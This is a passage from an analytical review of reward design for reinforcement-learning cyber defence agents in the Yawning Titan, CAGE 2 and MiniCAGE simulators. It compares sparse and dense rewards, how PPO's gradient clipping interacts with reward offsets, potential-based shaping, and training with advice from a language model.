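Skipping a Restore saves 0.5 but loses 0.9 on average, and it loses more if the attacker already holds a node. No action can lose less than 0.5 on any step, so no policy can beat restoring the entry node every time, which loses exactly 0.5 a step.

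The perfect defence is also the best policy under both dense rewards when the defender moves first and has decoys. Placing a decoy on the entry node at every step keeps the network clean and loses only 0.25 per step under CDN, while a Restore would lose at least 0.5 and a scan at least 0.9.

DN agents fell well short of the best return on their own reward, as expected of agents that had failed to learn. When the attacker moved first and there were no decoys, they averaged a ground truth score of 3.22. About 0.9 of that comes from the latest attack, so on average at least 2.3 nodes were still compromised at the end of a step. That corresponds to a DN return of about −230 or worse. SP agents in the same set-up had no compromised nodes at the end of any step, which gives a DN return of zero, so they outperformed the DN agents on the reward the DN agents had trained on.

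Some densely rewarded agents found the best policy. On the ten-node network with the attacker going first and no decoys, 12 of the 25 DN agents and five of the 25 CDN agents reached the perfect score of 0.90. The neural network can therefore represent the policy, and PPO can learn it under either reward, though not reliably.

This calculation covers only DN and CDN. The published Yawning Titan reward, with its 30% threshold, may well favour a different policy, and nobody can work out the best policy in CAGE 2 by hand.

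### What the agents did instead

Bates and colleagues counted how often the PPO agents with decoys used each action. The table gives the average number of uses per 100-step episode across all network sizes. Scans make up the rest.

| Action order | Action | SP | SPN | DN | CDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | Restore | 100 | 100 | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| Attacker first | Decoy | 0 | 0 | 11.6 | 18.7 |
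| Defender first | Restore | 0.6 | 32.7 | 59.8 | 41.1 |
| Defender first | Decoy | 99.4 | 67.3 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| Random | Restore | 59.1 | 73.5 | 89.4 | 80.7 |
| Random | Decoy | 40.9 | 26.5 | 10.6 | 17.9 |

When the attacker moves first, a decoy is a wasted step. Wasting even 12 steps in 100 matters because the attacker takes 0.9 nodes per step on average and the defender can restore at most one. A defender that restores on 88.4 steps can't keep up with 90 attacks, even if it never restores the wrong node. One that restores on 81.3 steps ends the episode almost nine nodes behind, if the network has that many. After a mistake, the defender can catch up only when the attacker idles, so each lost node takes about ten steps of perfect play to recover.

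This helps explain why the gap between the rewards grows with the size of the network. A careless defender soon loses both nodes of a two-node network, but on a 50-node network its losses keep growing. The counts are averages, though, and hide the difference between agents that restored a node on every step and those that restored much less often. They also don't show which node an agent restored.

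CDN penalises decoys less than Restores, which may have made the problem worse. Early in training, an agent loses most of the network whatever it does. Replacing a Restore with a decoy immediately reduces the penalty by 0.25, while a Restore helps only if it hits a compromised node. This could explain why CDN agents wasted more steps on decoys than DN agents did. But CDN agents never scanned, although a scan carries no penalty and is just as useless in this order. DN agents also placed decoys, although DN penalises no actions. The scores are also inconclusive. With the attacker first and decoys available, CDN agents did worse than DN agents on ten nodes (2.71 against 1.82) but better on 50.

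Another possible explanation is that DN rewards partly effective defences. When the attacker moved first and decoys were available, the best densely rewarded agents on the 50-node network apparently let the attacker keep the entry node and kept restoring the second one. If such an agent tries restoring the entry node instead, on 90% of steps the attacker has just taken the second node, so one node is still compromised at the end of the step and DN deducts 1 as before. The change immediately improves the reward only when the attacker idles.

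SP would give an agent in that position just as little reason to change. But SP gives no credit for reducing the number of nodes the attacker holds from 49 to one, so it doesn't draw agents toward that position. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by checking which nodes the agents restore as training proceeds.

### Did the sign of the reward matter?

SP gives only positive rewards and DN gives only negative ones, so the sign of the rewards could have caused the difference. Bates and colleagues tested this on the ten-node network by adding a constant to each reward. Subtracting 1 from SP gives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. Adding 10 to DN gives +1 for every node the attacker doesn't hold. All episodes last 100 steps, so neither change affects which policy is best.

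The table shows average scores, with the number of optimal agents out of 25 in brackets. There is no such count for random order.

| Set-up | SP | SP minus 1 | DN | DN plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, attacker first | 0.90 (25) | 0.90 (25) | 1.57 (12) | 1.49 (15) |
| No decoys, defender first | 3.91 (10) | 2.61 (20) | 1.76 (15) | 1.25 (17) |
| No decoys, random order | 1.35 | 1.35 | 6.85 | 6.43 |
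| Decoys, attacker first | 0.90 (25) | 0.90 (25) | 1.82 (7) | 1.64 (12) |
| Decoys, defender first | 0 (25) | 0 (25) | 1.48 (4) | 1.15 (15) |
| Decoys, random order | 0.99 | 1.22 | 6.33 | 6.80 |

Making SP negative or DN positive did not make either behave like the other, so the sign of the reward is not the main reason for the gap, though it did have some effect. DN agents did slightly better with the constant added in five of the six set-ups. In the set-up with decoys where the defender went first, the number of optimal agents rose from four to 15. SP agents also did better with the negative version in the one set-up where they struggled.

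### How a harmless constant can disrupt PPO

PPO trains a policy and a value function, which predicts the return from each state. In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik, Wan and colleagues show that in a task with no fixed end, adding a constant c to every reward shifts all the discounted values by c/(1 − γ), or 100c for γ = 0.99. In their example with three states and γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences of one or two points matter for choosing actions, but the agent also has to learn the common offset of 100. They found that standard methods perform much worse when the rewards include such an offset, and that subtracting the average reward fixes this. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) confirmed that this correction improved every algorithm it was tried with.

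Bates and colleagues identify a further problem in Stable-Baselines3, the software library they used. Training needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* adds the errors of the policy and the value function and calculates one gradient from the sum. If the gradient's length exceeds 0.5, the code shrinks the whole gradient to that length. This gradient clipping stops a single batch of unusual data from changing the weights too much.

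Suppose the policy's part of the gradient has length 0.3, the value function's part has length 0.4, and the two parts concern different weights. The total length is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the code leaves the gradient unchanged. If a constant in the reward then makes the value function's predictions badly wrong, and its part grows to 4, the total length becomes about 4.01. The code shrinks the whole gradient to an eighth of its size, or about 0.5. The policy's part falls from 0.3 to about 0.04, although nothing was wrong with the policy.

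The size of the reward can have the same effect. The code rescales the policy's learning signal to a standard size in each batch but doesn't rescale the value function's errors, so multiplying a reward by ten leaves the policy's part of the gradient unchanged and makes the value function's part larger. Evidence from video games also suggests that PPO is sensitive to the size of rewards. Sullivan et al., in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added techniques from another algorithm to PPO. On Atari games, these made a significant difference only when the rewards were left at their original size.

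Bates and colleagues gave the policy and the value function separate networks with separate clipping, and retuned some settings. They then subtracted each of five constants, ranging from −0.5 to 1.5, from SP. On the ten-node network without decoys, 249 of the 250 agents trained with a fixed order were optimal, so the constant hardly mattered. The results were less consistent with decoys, where the averages under random order ranged from 2.02 to 4.98. SP without a constant scored 2.69, worse than its 0.99 with the original PPO, so the new settings were not better everywhere.

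They also measured the size of the value function's gradient relative to the policy's. The ratio was lowest, at 4.3, for SP without a constant, and rose to 14.4 when they subtracted 1.5. They suggest this is why SP may be "a uniquely preferable reward function". Under SP, a completely lost network has a value of zero, close to what an untrained value function predicts.

This is hard to reconcile with the sign experiment. Bates and colleagues report that before they modified PPO, adding a constant to the reward made learning "highly ineffective". But in the sign experiment, SP minus 1 did as well as SP or better under both fixed orders. They don't publish the initial results for each constant, so it is unclear how much the shared clipping harmed learning. The two experiments may also have used different settings, since the paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 for PPO but calculates the values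 of shifted rewards with 0.92.

The clipping problem matters for the main comparison because DN produces much larger values than SP. With γ = 0.99, a permanently lost 50-node network has a value of −5,000 under DN, while the highest possible value under SP is 100. Part of DN's poor performance could therefore come from the software rather than the density of the reward. Consistent with this, DN agents did about as well as SPN agents under the two fixed orders when trained with DQN, which has no separate policy to share a clipping limit with. But they still collapsed under random order, which clipping in PPO can't explain.

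Bates and colleagues report no results for dense rewards with the modified PPO. Rerunning DN with separate clipping would show how much of the deficit remains, and so would dividing DN by the number of nodes, which keeps every reward between −1 and 0. Adding 10 to DN did not test this, because the rewards still ranged over ten points.

### Earlier evidence from CAGE 2

In their 2023 experiments, Bates and colleagues had already badly weakened the defence against the Meander attacker by dividing every CAGE 2 penalty by ten, which leaves the best policy unchanged. After 30 steps of an episode, the agents trained on the smaller penalties were only 1.5 points behind those trained on the standard ones, but after 100 they were 26.7 points behind. Against the B-line attacker, the agents trained on the smaller penalties learned more slowly but eventually caught up.

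Multiplying every penalty by ten did not do the damage that dividing by ten did, and it sped up early learning against B-line. Bates and colleagues suspect that the smaller penalties gave the agent too faint a signal. Another possible cause is that their version of PPO gave the agent a small fixed bonus for varying its actions. Unless the software rescales the rewards, dividing the penalties by ten makes this bonus ten times as large relative to them. Either way, the effect of reward size depends on how the algorithm is built, so a reward that trains badly with one version of PPO may train well with another.

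The same study also tested curiosity, an extra reward for reaching states that the agent's model of the network predicts badly. It is meant to encourage exploration when the main reward is rare.

| Training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| Standard reward plus curiosity | −18.1 | −19.0 |

Curiosity made the scores lower on average and more variable. In earlier work, it had nearly doubled the performance of an agent in the first CAGE competition. Bates and colleagues suggest that the 2023 agent had already learned everything it could, partly because it was built to choose the best decoy for each host automatically. If so, a lack of exploration did not limit that agent.

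### When sparse rewards fail

Bates and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward works if it matches the goal and the agent encounters it often enough in training. SN meets neither condition, because it ignores partial losses and its signal disappears as the defender improves. On a 50-node network, the attacker needs about 56 steps to take every node even if nobody resists. It makes about 90 attacks in an episode, so a defender that undoes slightly more than 40 of them will usually avoid the penalty. From then on, SN gives the agent nothing to learn from, although the attacker may still end the episode with almost the whole network.

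SP has the opposite problem, since an agent that never sees a clean network gets no reward. Yawning Titan largely avoids this because every episode starts with a clean network, so the defender begins at the goal and has to learn to stay there. In most tasks with sparse rewards, the agent begins far from the goal and has to find it by chance. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) proves, for a simple class of tasks without randomness, that the number of updates an algorithm needs to find a path depends on the distance from the starting state to the goal.

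In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed robot arm to a target. One reward penalised the arm's distance from the target at every step. The other was −1 at every step until the arm arrived, which they class as sparse because it never varies along the way. Agents learned faster with the distance reward, but those trained on the sparse reward eventually reached the target two to three times as fast. On the harder version of the task, they also scored better on the distance reward, just as SP agents beat DN agents on DN.

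Vasan and colleagues also found that learning went better when the untrained agent reached the goal by chance more often. For their algorithm and settings, they considered ten times in 20,000 steps enough. An SP agent can easily exceed this. Suppose the attacker moves first on a 50-node network without decoys, and an untrained agent is equally likely to scan or to restore any given node. The first step ends clean if the attacker idles or the agent restores the entry node, and the chance of one or the other is about 12%. Since 20,000 steps make up 200 episodes, the first steps alone bring about 24 rewards.

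When the defender moves first without decoys, the same count gives about 20 rewards, which also passes the mark. But SP agents struggled in this setting because their actions affect the reward less. If the attacker moves first, restoring the entry node raises the chance of a clean step from 10% to 100%. If the defender moves first, a step can end clean only when the attacker idles, so restoring a compromised entry node raises the chance of a reward from zero to 10%. The agent needs many more episodes to learn from such a small effect.

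Recovering from mistakes is also slow in this set-up. A defender that has lost ten nodes needs about 100 steps of perfect play, a whole episode, to clear the network. An untrained SP agent on a large network therefore gets almost all its rewards in the first few steps, and for the rest of the episode it can't tell better actions from worse ones. The DN reward still provides a useful signal in those later steps, which fits the finding that DN agents did better than SP agents in this set-up on networks of ten or more nodes.

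SPN's extra penalty probably helps for the same reason. On the ten-node network with the defender first and no decoys, all 25 SPN agents were optimal, compared with ten of the 25 SP agents. A poor defender often loses all ten nodes, so the penalty for total loss gives it something to avoid while clean steps are still rare. Once the agent has learned to avoid total loss, it receives only the reward for a clean network. On 50 nodes, total loss is less common, and only three of the 25 SPN agents were optimal.

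Decoys remove the problem when the defender moves first, because a decoy on the entry node raises the chance of a clean step from 10% to 100%. When the defender moved first, SP agents with decoys were optimal on every network of up to 20 nodes.

SP also requires a clean state that the simulator can recognise and the defender can maintain. Bates and colleagues do not settle how far this extends to real networks. The requirement is already a problem in CAGE 2, where the attacker has a permanent foothold and the network is never completely clean.

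## Are densely rewarded defenders riskier in a simulated enterprise network?

In MiniCAGE, the answer depends on how risk is measured. Agents trained on the standard dense reward lost about as many machines on average as agents trained on SP or SPN, had milder worst cases, and almost never let the attacker disrupt the factory. But they let the attacker gain root access to important servers far more often.

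### Average and worst-case scores

Bates and colleagues again trained 25 agents on each reward and tested them as they had in Yawning Titan. Training lasted 2.5 million steps, and the only attacker was B-line. The dense reward was CAGE 2's own. They did not test a plain penalty per compromised host, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a dense signal from the effect of hand-set penalty sizes. SP can give a reward here only if it ignores User 0, because the attacker never loses that machine.

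The table gives ground truth scores, where lower is better.

| Reward | PPO average (95% interval) | PPO worst 5% | DQN average (95% interval) | DQN worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 1.29 (1.24 to 1.34) | 3.11 | 1.48 (1.42 to 1.55) | 2.97 |
| SPN | 1.35 (1.23 to 1.48) | 2.93 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.58) | 2.85 |
| Standard dense | 1.41 (1.31 to 1.51) | 2.02 | 1.57 (1.52 to 1.63) | 2.32 |
| SN | 2.77 (2.66 to 2.87) | 3.64 | 2.75 (2.67 to 2.84) | 3.65 |

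With PPO, the intervals for SP and the dense reward overlap slightly, between 1.31 and 1.34, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two sets of results are independent, the gap of 0.12 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.23, so SP is probably a little better on average. The gap between SPN and the dense reward could easily be chance. In Yawning Titan, by contrast, PPO agents that could use decoys lost more than twice as many nodes with DN as with SP.

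The order reverses in the worst 5% of episodes, where SP's score is 54% higher than the dense reward's with PPO and 28% higher with DQN. The worst-5% score here is 2.4 times the average for SP and 1.4 times for the dense reward, whereas in Yawning Titan, with PPO and decoys, it was 5% to 8% above the average for every reward. Without the worst 5% of episodes, the PPO averages are 1.19 for SP and 1.38 for the dense reward, so SP agents did slightly better in ordinary episodes despite doing much worse in bad ones.

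A team can discard a bad agent after testing, so it matters whether the bad episodes come from a few agents or from all of them. Bates and colleagues define the measure over test episodes but once describe it as covering the worst 5% of policies, which would be about one of the 25 agents. The narrow interval for SP suggests that the bad episodes were spread over many agents. If that interval describes variation among the 25 agents, a single agent averaging about 3 would have widened it to around ±0.15, but the published interval is ±0.05.

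The reliability measures are also mixed. With PPO, dispersion across runs was 0.46 for SP, 0.47 for SPN and 0.31 for the dense reward, so training on the dense reward was more reproducible by this measure. Dispersion across time was lower for the sparse rewards (0.00034 for SP) than for the dense reward (0.00055). Both measures depend on the units or rescaling of each reward, so neither is strong evidence.

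### Where the attacker got to

Bates and colleagues also counted how often the attacker gained privileged access in each part of the network and how often it completed an Impact on the operational server. Both counts are averages per 100-step episode.

| Reward | Access on user hosts | Access on enterprise hosts | Access on operational server | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 20.64 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
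| SPN | 22.16 | 2.72 | 3.94 | 2.56 |
| Standard dense | 4.20 | 21.80 | 8.12 | 0.03 |
| SN | 1.07 | 2.25 | 11.55 | 4.93 |

SP agents confined more than 90% of the attacker's privileged accesses to user machines, which are the least valuable. Against dense agents, the attacker gained privileged access to the operational server about eight times per episode but completed an Impact only about once in 33 episodes.

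Bates and colleagues call these figures access counts in one place and successful privilege escalations in another. Either way, they don't measure how long the attacker stayed. SN agents allowed the fewest total accesses of any group, about 15 per episode, but the attacker kept the few machines it gained, and these agents had by far the worst ground truth score.

For the same reason, the low count on user machines under the dense reward doesn't mean those machines were safe. B-line has to pass through a user machine to reach the enterprise servers. If the defender leaves that machine alone and keeps clearing the server behind it, B-line retakes the server repeatedly but needs to take the user machine only once.

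The ratio of Impacts to accesses on the operational server differs even more. Dense agents suffered one Impact for roughly every 270 accesses, while SP agents suffered 0.85 for every access. Apparently, dense agents were very good at evicting an attacker that had reached the server, while SP agents were good at keeping it away but poor at dealing with it once it arrived. An attacker that keeps its access to the server can disrupt it on every remaining step, so SP's average of 0.28 may come from a few episodes in which this happened many times.

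### How the agents defended the network

The next table shows how often the agents used the main defensive actions in each episode, again with PPO.

| Action | SP | SPN | Standard dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore, all machines | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |
| Restore, user hosts | 62.93 | 62.86 | 16.31 |
| Restore, enterprise hosts | 3.01 | 5.18 | 57.36 |
| Restore, operational server | 0.38 | 7.15 | 11.91 |
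| Remove, all machines | 15.39 | 10.63 | 3.34 |
| Decoy, enterprise hosts | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.94 |

Where the agents used Restore fits the penalties in the standard reward. One clean step on an enterprise server offsets the penalty for restoring it, while a user machine needs at least ten clean steps. Dense agents used two thirds of their Restores on enterprise hosts, and SP agents used 95% of theirs on user hosts.

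The dense reward was the only one of the three that penalised Restore, yet dense agents used it most. SP agents used it 22% less often without any penalty. Bates and colleagues see this as evidence that sparse rewards can lead agents to use disruptive actions such as Restore sparingly. This use is sparing only by comparison, since SP agents still reset a machine on two steps out of three.

The agents may simply have restored machines wherever the attacker was. Dense agents used 2.6 Restores on enterprise hosts for each privileged access there, and SP agents used 3.0 on user hosts for each access there. If so, the more important question is why dense agents let the attacker reach the enterprise servers.

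The way Restore works may have kept them there. In Le and Stadler's (2025) formal model of the original CAGE 2 simulator, from *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, a Restore also deletes every decoy on the machine. Each time a dense agent restored an enterprise server, it would therefore have exposed the real services to the next attack, and it seldom put decoys back. SP and SPN agents placed about five decoys on enterprise hosts per episode and rarely restored those hosts, so their decoys could stay in place.

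The Remove action carries no penalty, but it would not have helped the dense agents much once the attacker was inside. According to Le and Stadler, it works only if the attacker broke in through a service with ordinary user rights. Most of the exploitable services they list on enterprise servers give superuser rights immediately, and then only Restore works. Nobody has tested whether this cycle explains the dense agents' behaviour, but counting the decoys in place at each step would be a simple check.

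### How the agents scored on the standard reward

Bates and colleagues also scored all the agents on CAGE 2's own reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The last column shows the average multiplied by 100 steps.

| Trained on | Mean per step | Median per step | Mean per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | −1.37 | −0.97 | −137 |
| SPN | −1.01 | −0.96 | −101 |
| Standard dense | −0.99 | −1.09 | −99 |
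| SN | −2.25 | −2.04 | −225 |

SPN agents nearly matched the dense agents on the dense agents' own training reward. By the median, both SP and SPN agents did better than the dense agents. SP's mean was much worse than its median, which is consistent with mostly good results and a few very bad ones.

None of these scores is good. The next table compares the main ones with published scores against B-line over 100 steps. Wolk and colleagues report scores for the organisers' baselines and their own tuned PPO agent. Le and Stadler report scores for the competition winner, CARDIFF, and their own agent, BF-PPO, which combines PPO with a running estimate of the network's true state.

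| Defender | Simulator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BF-PPO | Original CAGE 2 | −12.8 |
| CARDIFF | Original CAGE 2 | −13.8 |
| Tuned PPO | Original CAGE 2 | −17.0 |
| Organisers' PPO baseline | Original CAGE 2 | −30.2 |
| PPO trained on the standard dense reward | MiniCAGE | −99 |
| PPO trained on SP | MiniCAGE | −137 |
| Hand-written rule that only restores | Original CAGE 2 | −184.3 |
| Random actions | Original CAGE 2 | −726.9 |
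| No defence | Original CAGE 2 | −1,134.0 |

The dense agents lost more than three times as many points as the organisers' PPO baseline. The two simulators differ because the original had faults in its penalties, but total rewards agreed closely when Emerson and colleagues ran three simple defenders against two attackers in both. McFadden and colleagues, whose team includes all three researchers behind the main experiments, also trained PPO agents in MiniCAGE. Agents tested under their training conditions scored between −15.8 and −19.0 against B-line. If those episodes also lasted 100 steps, the dense agents in the reward comparison lost about five times as many points in the same simulator.

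The cause of this difference is unclear. Bates and colleagues used the software library's default settings without tuning them. McFadden and colleagues found that changing a single setting, such as the learning rate or the discount factor, drastically affected PPO's results in MiniCAGE.

Whatever the cause, the dense agents' behaviour was far from optimal for their own reward. An agent that loses only 12.8 points per episode can use Restore at most about 13 times on average, while the dense agents used it about 86 times. Their heavy losses on enterprise servers therefore reflect a failure to learn the policy that scores best under the standard reward, as with the DN agents in Yawning Titan. The reward's penalties may have made that failure more likely.

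### Do the published figures fit together?

The standard reward also gives a rough check on how long the attacker stayed. Dense agents lost about 99 points per episode, 85.6 of them from Restores and 0.3 from Impacts. The other 13 or so points were for machines that the attacker still held when the simulator calculated the reward. Each server held at that moment deducts a point. The attacker gained privileged access to enterprise hosts or the operational server about 30 times, so more than half of these accesses must have ended within the same step.

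That is possible only if the attacker moves first and the defender's Restore follows. Bates and colleagues describe this order as standard in CAGE, but Le and Stadler, and also McFadden and colleagues, say that the defender moves first in the original design. If the defender had moved first in these tests, every new access would have lasted until the end of the step, and the dense agents would have lost at least 115 points.

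The figures for the sparse agents are harder to reconcile. Restores and Impacts account for 100.8 of the 101 points that SPN agents lost, which leaves almost nothing for compromised machines. But the attacker must hold the operational server to disrupt it, so there should be some further penalty. For SP agents, Restores and Impacts account for only 69 of the 137 points lost. The other 68 would have to come from machines that the attacker held, and the penalties for user machines are too small to explain most of that. The attacker would need to have held servers for about 60 steps per episode after gaining access to them fewer than twice.

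The counts and scores may come from different test runs, or one of the tables may contain an error. The comparison between SP and SPN is the most doubtful, because SPN agents reportedly suffered nine times as many Impacts as SP agents but scored 36 points better on a reward that deducts 10 points for each Impact. The dense agents suffered fewer Impacts than either sparse group, whichever sparse count is right.

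### Two explanations for the dense agents' safer server

Bates and colleagues offer two explanations for the sparse agents' worse tail. One is that these agents did not explore enough, which better training settings might fix. The other is disruption of the operational server. SP's mean score was 38 points worse than the dense reward's, however, and by the published counts the extra Impacts under SP account for only 2.5 of those points per episode.

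SP agents had fewer chances to practise defending the operational server, since a trained SP agent sees the attacker there about once in three episodes. But the SP reward also gives them little guidance when this happens, because it is 0 whether the attacker holds one laptop or is disrupting the factory. An SP agent therefore has a reason to clear the server only as part of clearing the whole network. More exploration would not change that, but better training could help indirectly by letting the attacker reach the server less often.

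The second explanation is that sacrificing the enterprise hosts and keeping the attacker stuck near its target may be the best way to protect the operational server above all else. Bates and colleagues call such a defence untenable in the real world. The scores of BF-PPO and CARDIFF show that it is a poor policy under the standard reward, at least in the way the dense agents carried it out. The scores don't show whether it minimises Impacts, because a loss of 12.8 points could include about one Impact per episode, and the dense agents had only 0.03. Researchers could settle this by counting Impacts and privileged accesses for one of the high-scoring agents.

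### Three kinds of risk

The rewards rank differently on three kinds of risk: how bad a defender's bad episodes are, whether it loses the most important asset, and how regularly it lets the attacker get within reach of that asset.

| Risk | Measure | SP | SPN | Standard dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tail outcomes | Worst-5% score with PPO | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Loss of the critical asset | Impacts per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
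| Attacker close to the asset | Accesses on enterprise hosts and the operational server | 1.64 | 6.66 | 29.92 |

The dense reward does best on the first two, and SP on the last. If losing the asset means losing control of it, even briefly, SP also does better on that measure, with 0.33 accesses on the operational server compared with 8.12 for the dense reward.

Bates and colleagues say in their abstract that suitable sparse rewards yield agents with "lower-risk policies". This holds for PPO in Yawning Titan, but in MiniCAGE it is false by their own formal measure of risk with both training algorithms, and they acknowledge the sparse agents' worse tail in an appendix. They defend the sparse agents in MiniCAGE for keeping the attacker away from valuable machines, which is a reasonable concern but different from the risk they formally measure.

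Which risk matters most depends on what the organisation is protecting. A factory that mainly needs to keep running might prefer the dense agents, since Impacts would disrupt its operations. A company with customer records on its enterprise servers might not, because an intruder with root access can copy data before the defender resets the machine. The dense agents also reset those servers 57 times per episode, and Mujtaba and colleagues note that each Restore interrupts service for one step.

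The dense agents' good record on Impacts also depends on Restore being fast. Eight times per episode, the attacker was one action away from disrupting the factory when the defender evicted it. If a Restore took even one step longer, many of those near misses could become Impacts, and in CAGE 4 a Restore takes five steps.

McFadden and colleagues tested how sensitive MiniCAGE agents are to timing by changing the order of moves after training. Agents trained with the defender moving first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first fell only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was switched. The experiment did not compare rewards, so it can't show whether sparsely rewarded agents would be less sensitive to move order.

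Changing the attacker hurt performance even more. Agents trained against B-line scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against Meander, which tries to take over every machine it finds. Meander would test SP and dense agents differently. SP agents already fight the attacker mainly on user machines, where Meander begins, while dense agents leave many of those machines undefended. But the SP agents were trained only against an attacker that takes the shortest path, and they handle the operational server badly when an attacker reaches it.

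## What can designers do instead of pricing everything by hand?

The simplest alternative is to leave out most of the hand-set rewards and penalties. Bates and colleagues recommend a sparse reward that matches the goal as the default. They warn against rewards that depend only on a bad outcome, as SN does, because the signal fades as the defender improves. They also warn that shifting a reward by a constant can affect learning, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

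The other three recommendations concern testing. Researchers should score agents on the number of hosts actually compromised, randomise the order of moves, and report worst-case scores and the reliability of training as well as averages. This is good advice whichever reward a designer picks. The case for sparse rewards is weaker. Bates and colleagues base it partly on the lower risk of the resulting policies, but their own worst-5% scores in MiniCAGE suggest the opposite.

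Twenty-five specialists from universities, industry and government met online in November 2025 to discuss how to build better simulators for cyber defence. In guidelines written afterwards, Hicks and colleagues also favour sparse rewards. They advise designers to justify the reward by the defensive goal and to reward only a few states, which the agent must be able to reach. If exploration is difficult on a large network, designers can start training on a small one and enlarge it in stages. Hicks and colleagues also go further than randomising the order of turns, recommending that designers avoid turns where possible and give each action a realistic duration.

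Chris Hicks and Elizabeth Bates co-wrote both the guidelines and the paper on the 2026 experiments, so the two sets of advice aren't independent. The guidelines also don't record how many of the 25 specialists supported each recommendation.

Hicks and colleagues describe the general goal as a system that keeps meeting its users' demands while its hosts stay uncompromised. SP covers only whether hosts are compromised. A fuller sparse reward might give +1 only when no host is compromised and every essential service is reachable. Designers would not have to set numerical weights for security and availability, but the agent would earn the reward less often. The reward also would not guide the agent when it has to sacrifice one for the other, for example when only a reset will remove an intruder from a busy server. Bates and colleagues did not test such a reward.

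Penalising disruption of the most important asset in a sparse reward is not enough to protect it either. In MiniCAGE, SN gives −1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server (an Impact) and 0 otherwise, and SPN adds the same penalty to SP. By the published counts, agents trained on SN or SPN suffered far more Impacts than those trained on the standard dense reward.

### Guiding the training with extra rewards

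A designer who keeps the dense reward can try to make it easier to learn from. Potential-based shaping is the obvious candidate because it leaves the best policy unchanged, except for any effect of the leftover term at the end of an episode. Bates and colleagues call it an open question whether designers can construct a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network.

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) built a potential from the defender's observations. It falls as the visible signs of compromise become more severe or affect more important machines. They tested it at three strengths as a baseline for their own method, which uses advice from a language model during training.

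In this method, a PPO agent trains as usual while the software records each moment when the attacker takes over a new machine. After a warm-up, the software sends up to 20 of these moments to the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite every tenth training batch, and the model recommends an action for particular machines. The agent earns a bonus of 0.01 when its action matches the advice and a smaller bonus when its action is related. The language model never chooses the agent's actions, and the trained agent runs without it.

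The table gives the final average scores in CAGE 2 and its predecessor, CAGE 1, which also has 13 hosts but only 54 actions. Scores closer to zero are better, and the last column gives the best of the three strengths.

| Setting | PPO with advice | Plain PPO | PPO with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
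| CAGE 2, B-line | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The agents with advice did best in all four settings and learned faster. After 100,000 steps against B-line in CAGE 2, they scored −61.3, compared with −89.7 for plain PPO. But Martinez and colleagues tested each agent on only 20 episodes and don't state how many training runs the averages cover, so small gaps, such as the 1.8 points in the last row, could be due to chance.

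Potential-based shaping finished behind plain PPO in three of the four settings. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but not that an agent will learn it easily. A potential based on visible threats could make learning harder by penalising the agent when it discovers an intruder. Suppose the potential is 0 when a server looks clean and −1 when it looks compromised, with γ = 0.99. An agent that inspects the server and finds a hidden intruder receives a shaping reward of −0.99. If it evicts the intruder on the next step, it receives +1, which brings the discounted total to zero, the same as for an agent that never inspects. Early in training, the agent seldom follows a discovery with the right eviction, so inspecting machines mostly seems to bring penalties.

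The leftover term may add to the problem. Martinez and colleagues describe no correction for it, so an agent could gain reward by ending the episode with few visible alerts, whether or not the intruder had gone. They did not investigate why the shaped agents did worse, and both explanations are untested.

The bonus for following advice has no guarantee, because it depends on the action, but it is too small to do much damage. It can add at most 1 point over 100 steps, so the best policy under the modified reward can score at most 1 point below the true best on the original reward. In CAGE 2, deliberately losing machines to collect bonuses would not raise the agent's total reward, since a lost user machine deducts 0.1 per step. These limits assume that the bonus and the reward use the same units. Martinez and colleagues mention normalising data during training, and if that shrinks the rewards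 before the software adds the bonus, the bonus has a larger effect.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. When the model's latest reply doesn't mention a newly lost machine, the software recommends Restore for that machine at full weight. A fixed rule that always recommended Restore might therefore achieve some of the same improvement, but Martinez and colleagues don't test one.

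Every agent was scored on CAGE's own reward, so the results show that advice helps an agent maximise that reward, but not whether the reward is right. An agent could improve its score by giving up user machines to avoid Restore penalties, and the average scores would not reveal this.

The score for plain PPO is also relevant to comparing dense and sparse rewards. Martinez and colleagues trained it on the standard CAGE 2 reward for 300,000 steps, using the same software library as Bates and colleagues, and it scored −21.5 against B-line. The dense agents in the MiniCAGE experiments trained for 2.5 million steps and scored about −99. The reason for the gap is uncertain because the simulators and some settings differ, and Martinez and colleagues tested their agents without random action choices. Still, a designer whose densely rewarded agent performs badly should check the training settings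 before replacing the reward.

Dasgupta's extra rewards, meant to help defenders keep up with attackers who change strategy, improved results across several network layouts. But someone still has to decide which nodes are important, and unless the extra rewards are potential-based, they can change which policy is best, just as hand-set reward values can.

### Asking a language model to write the reward

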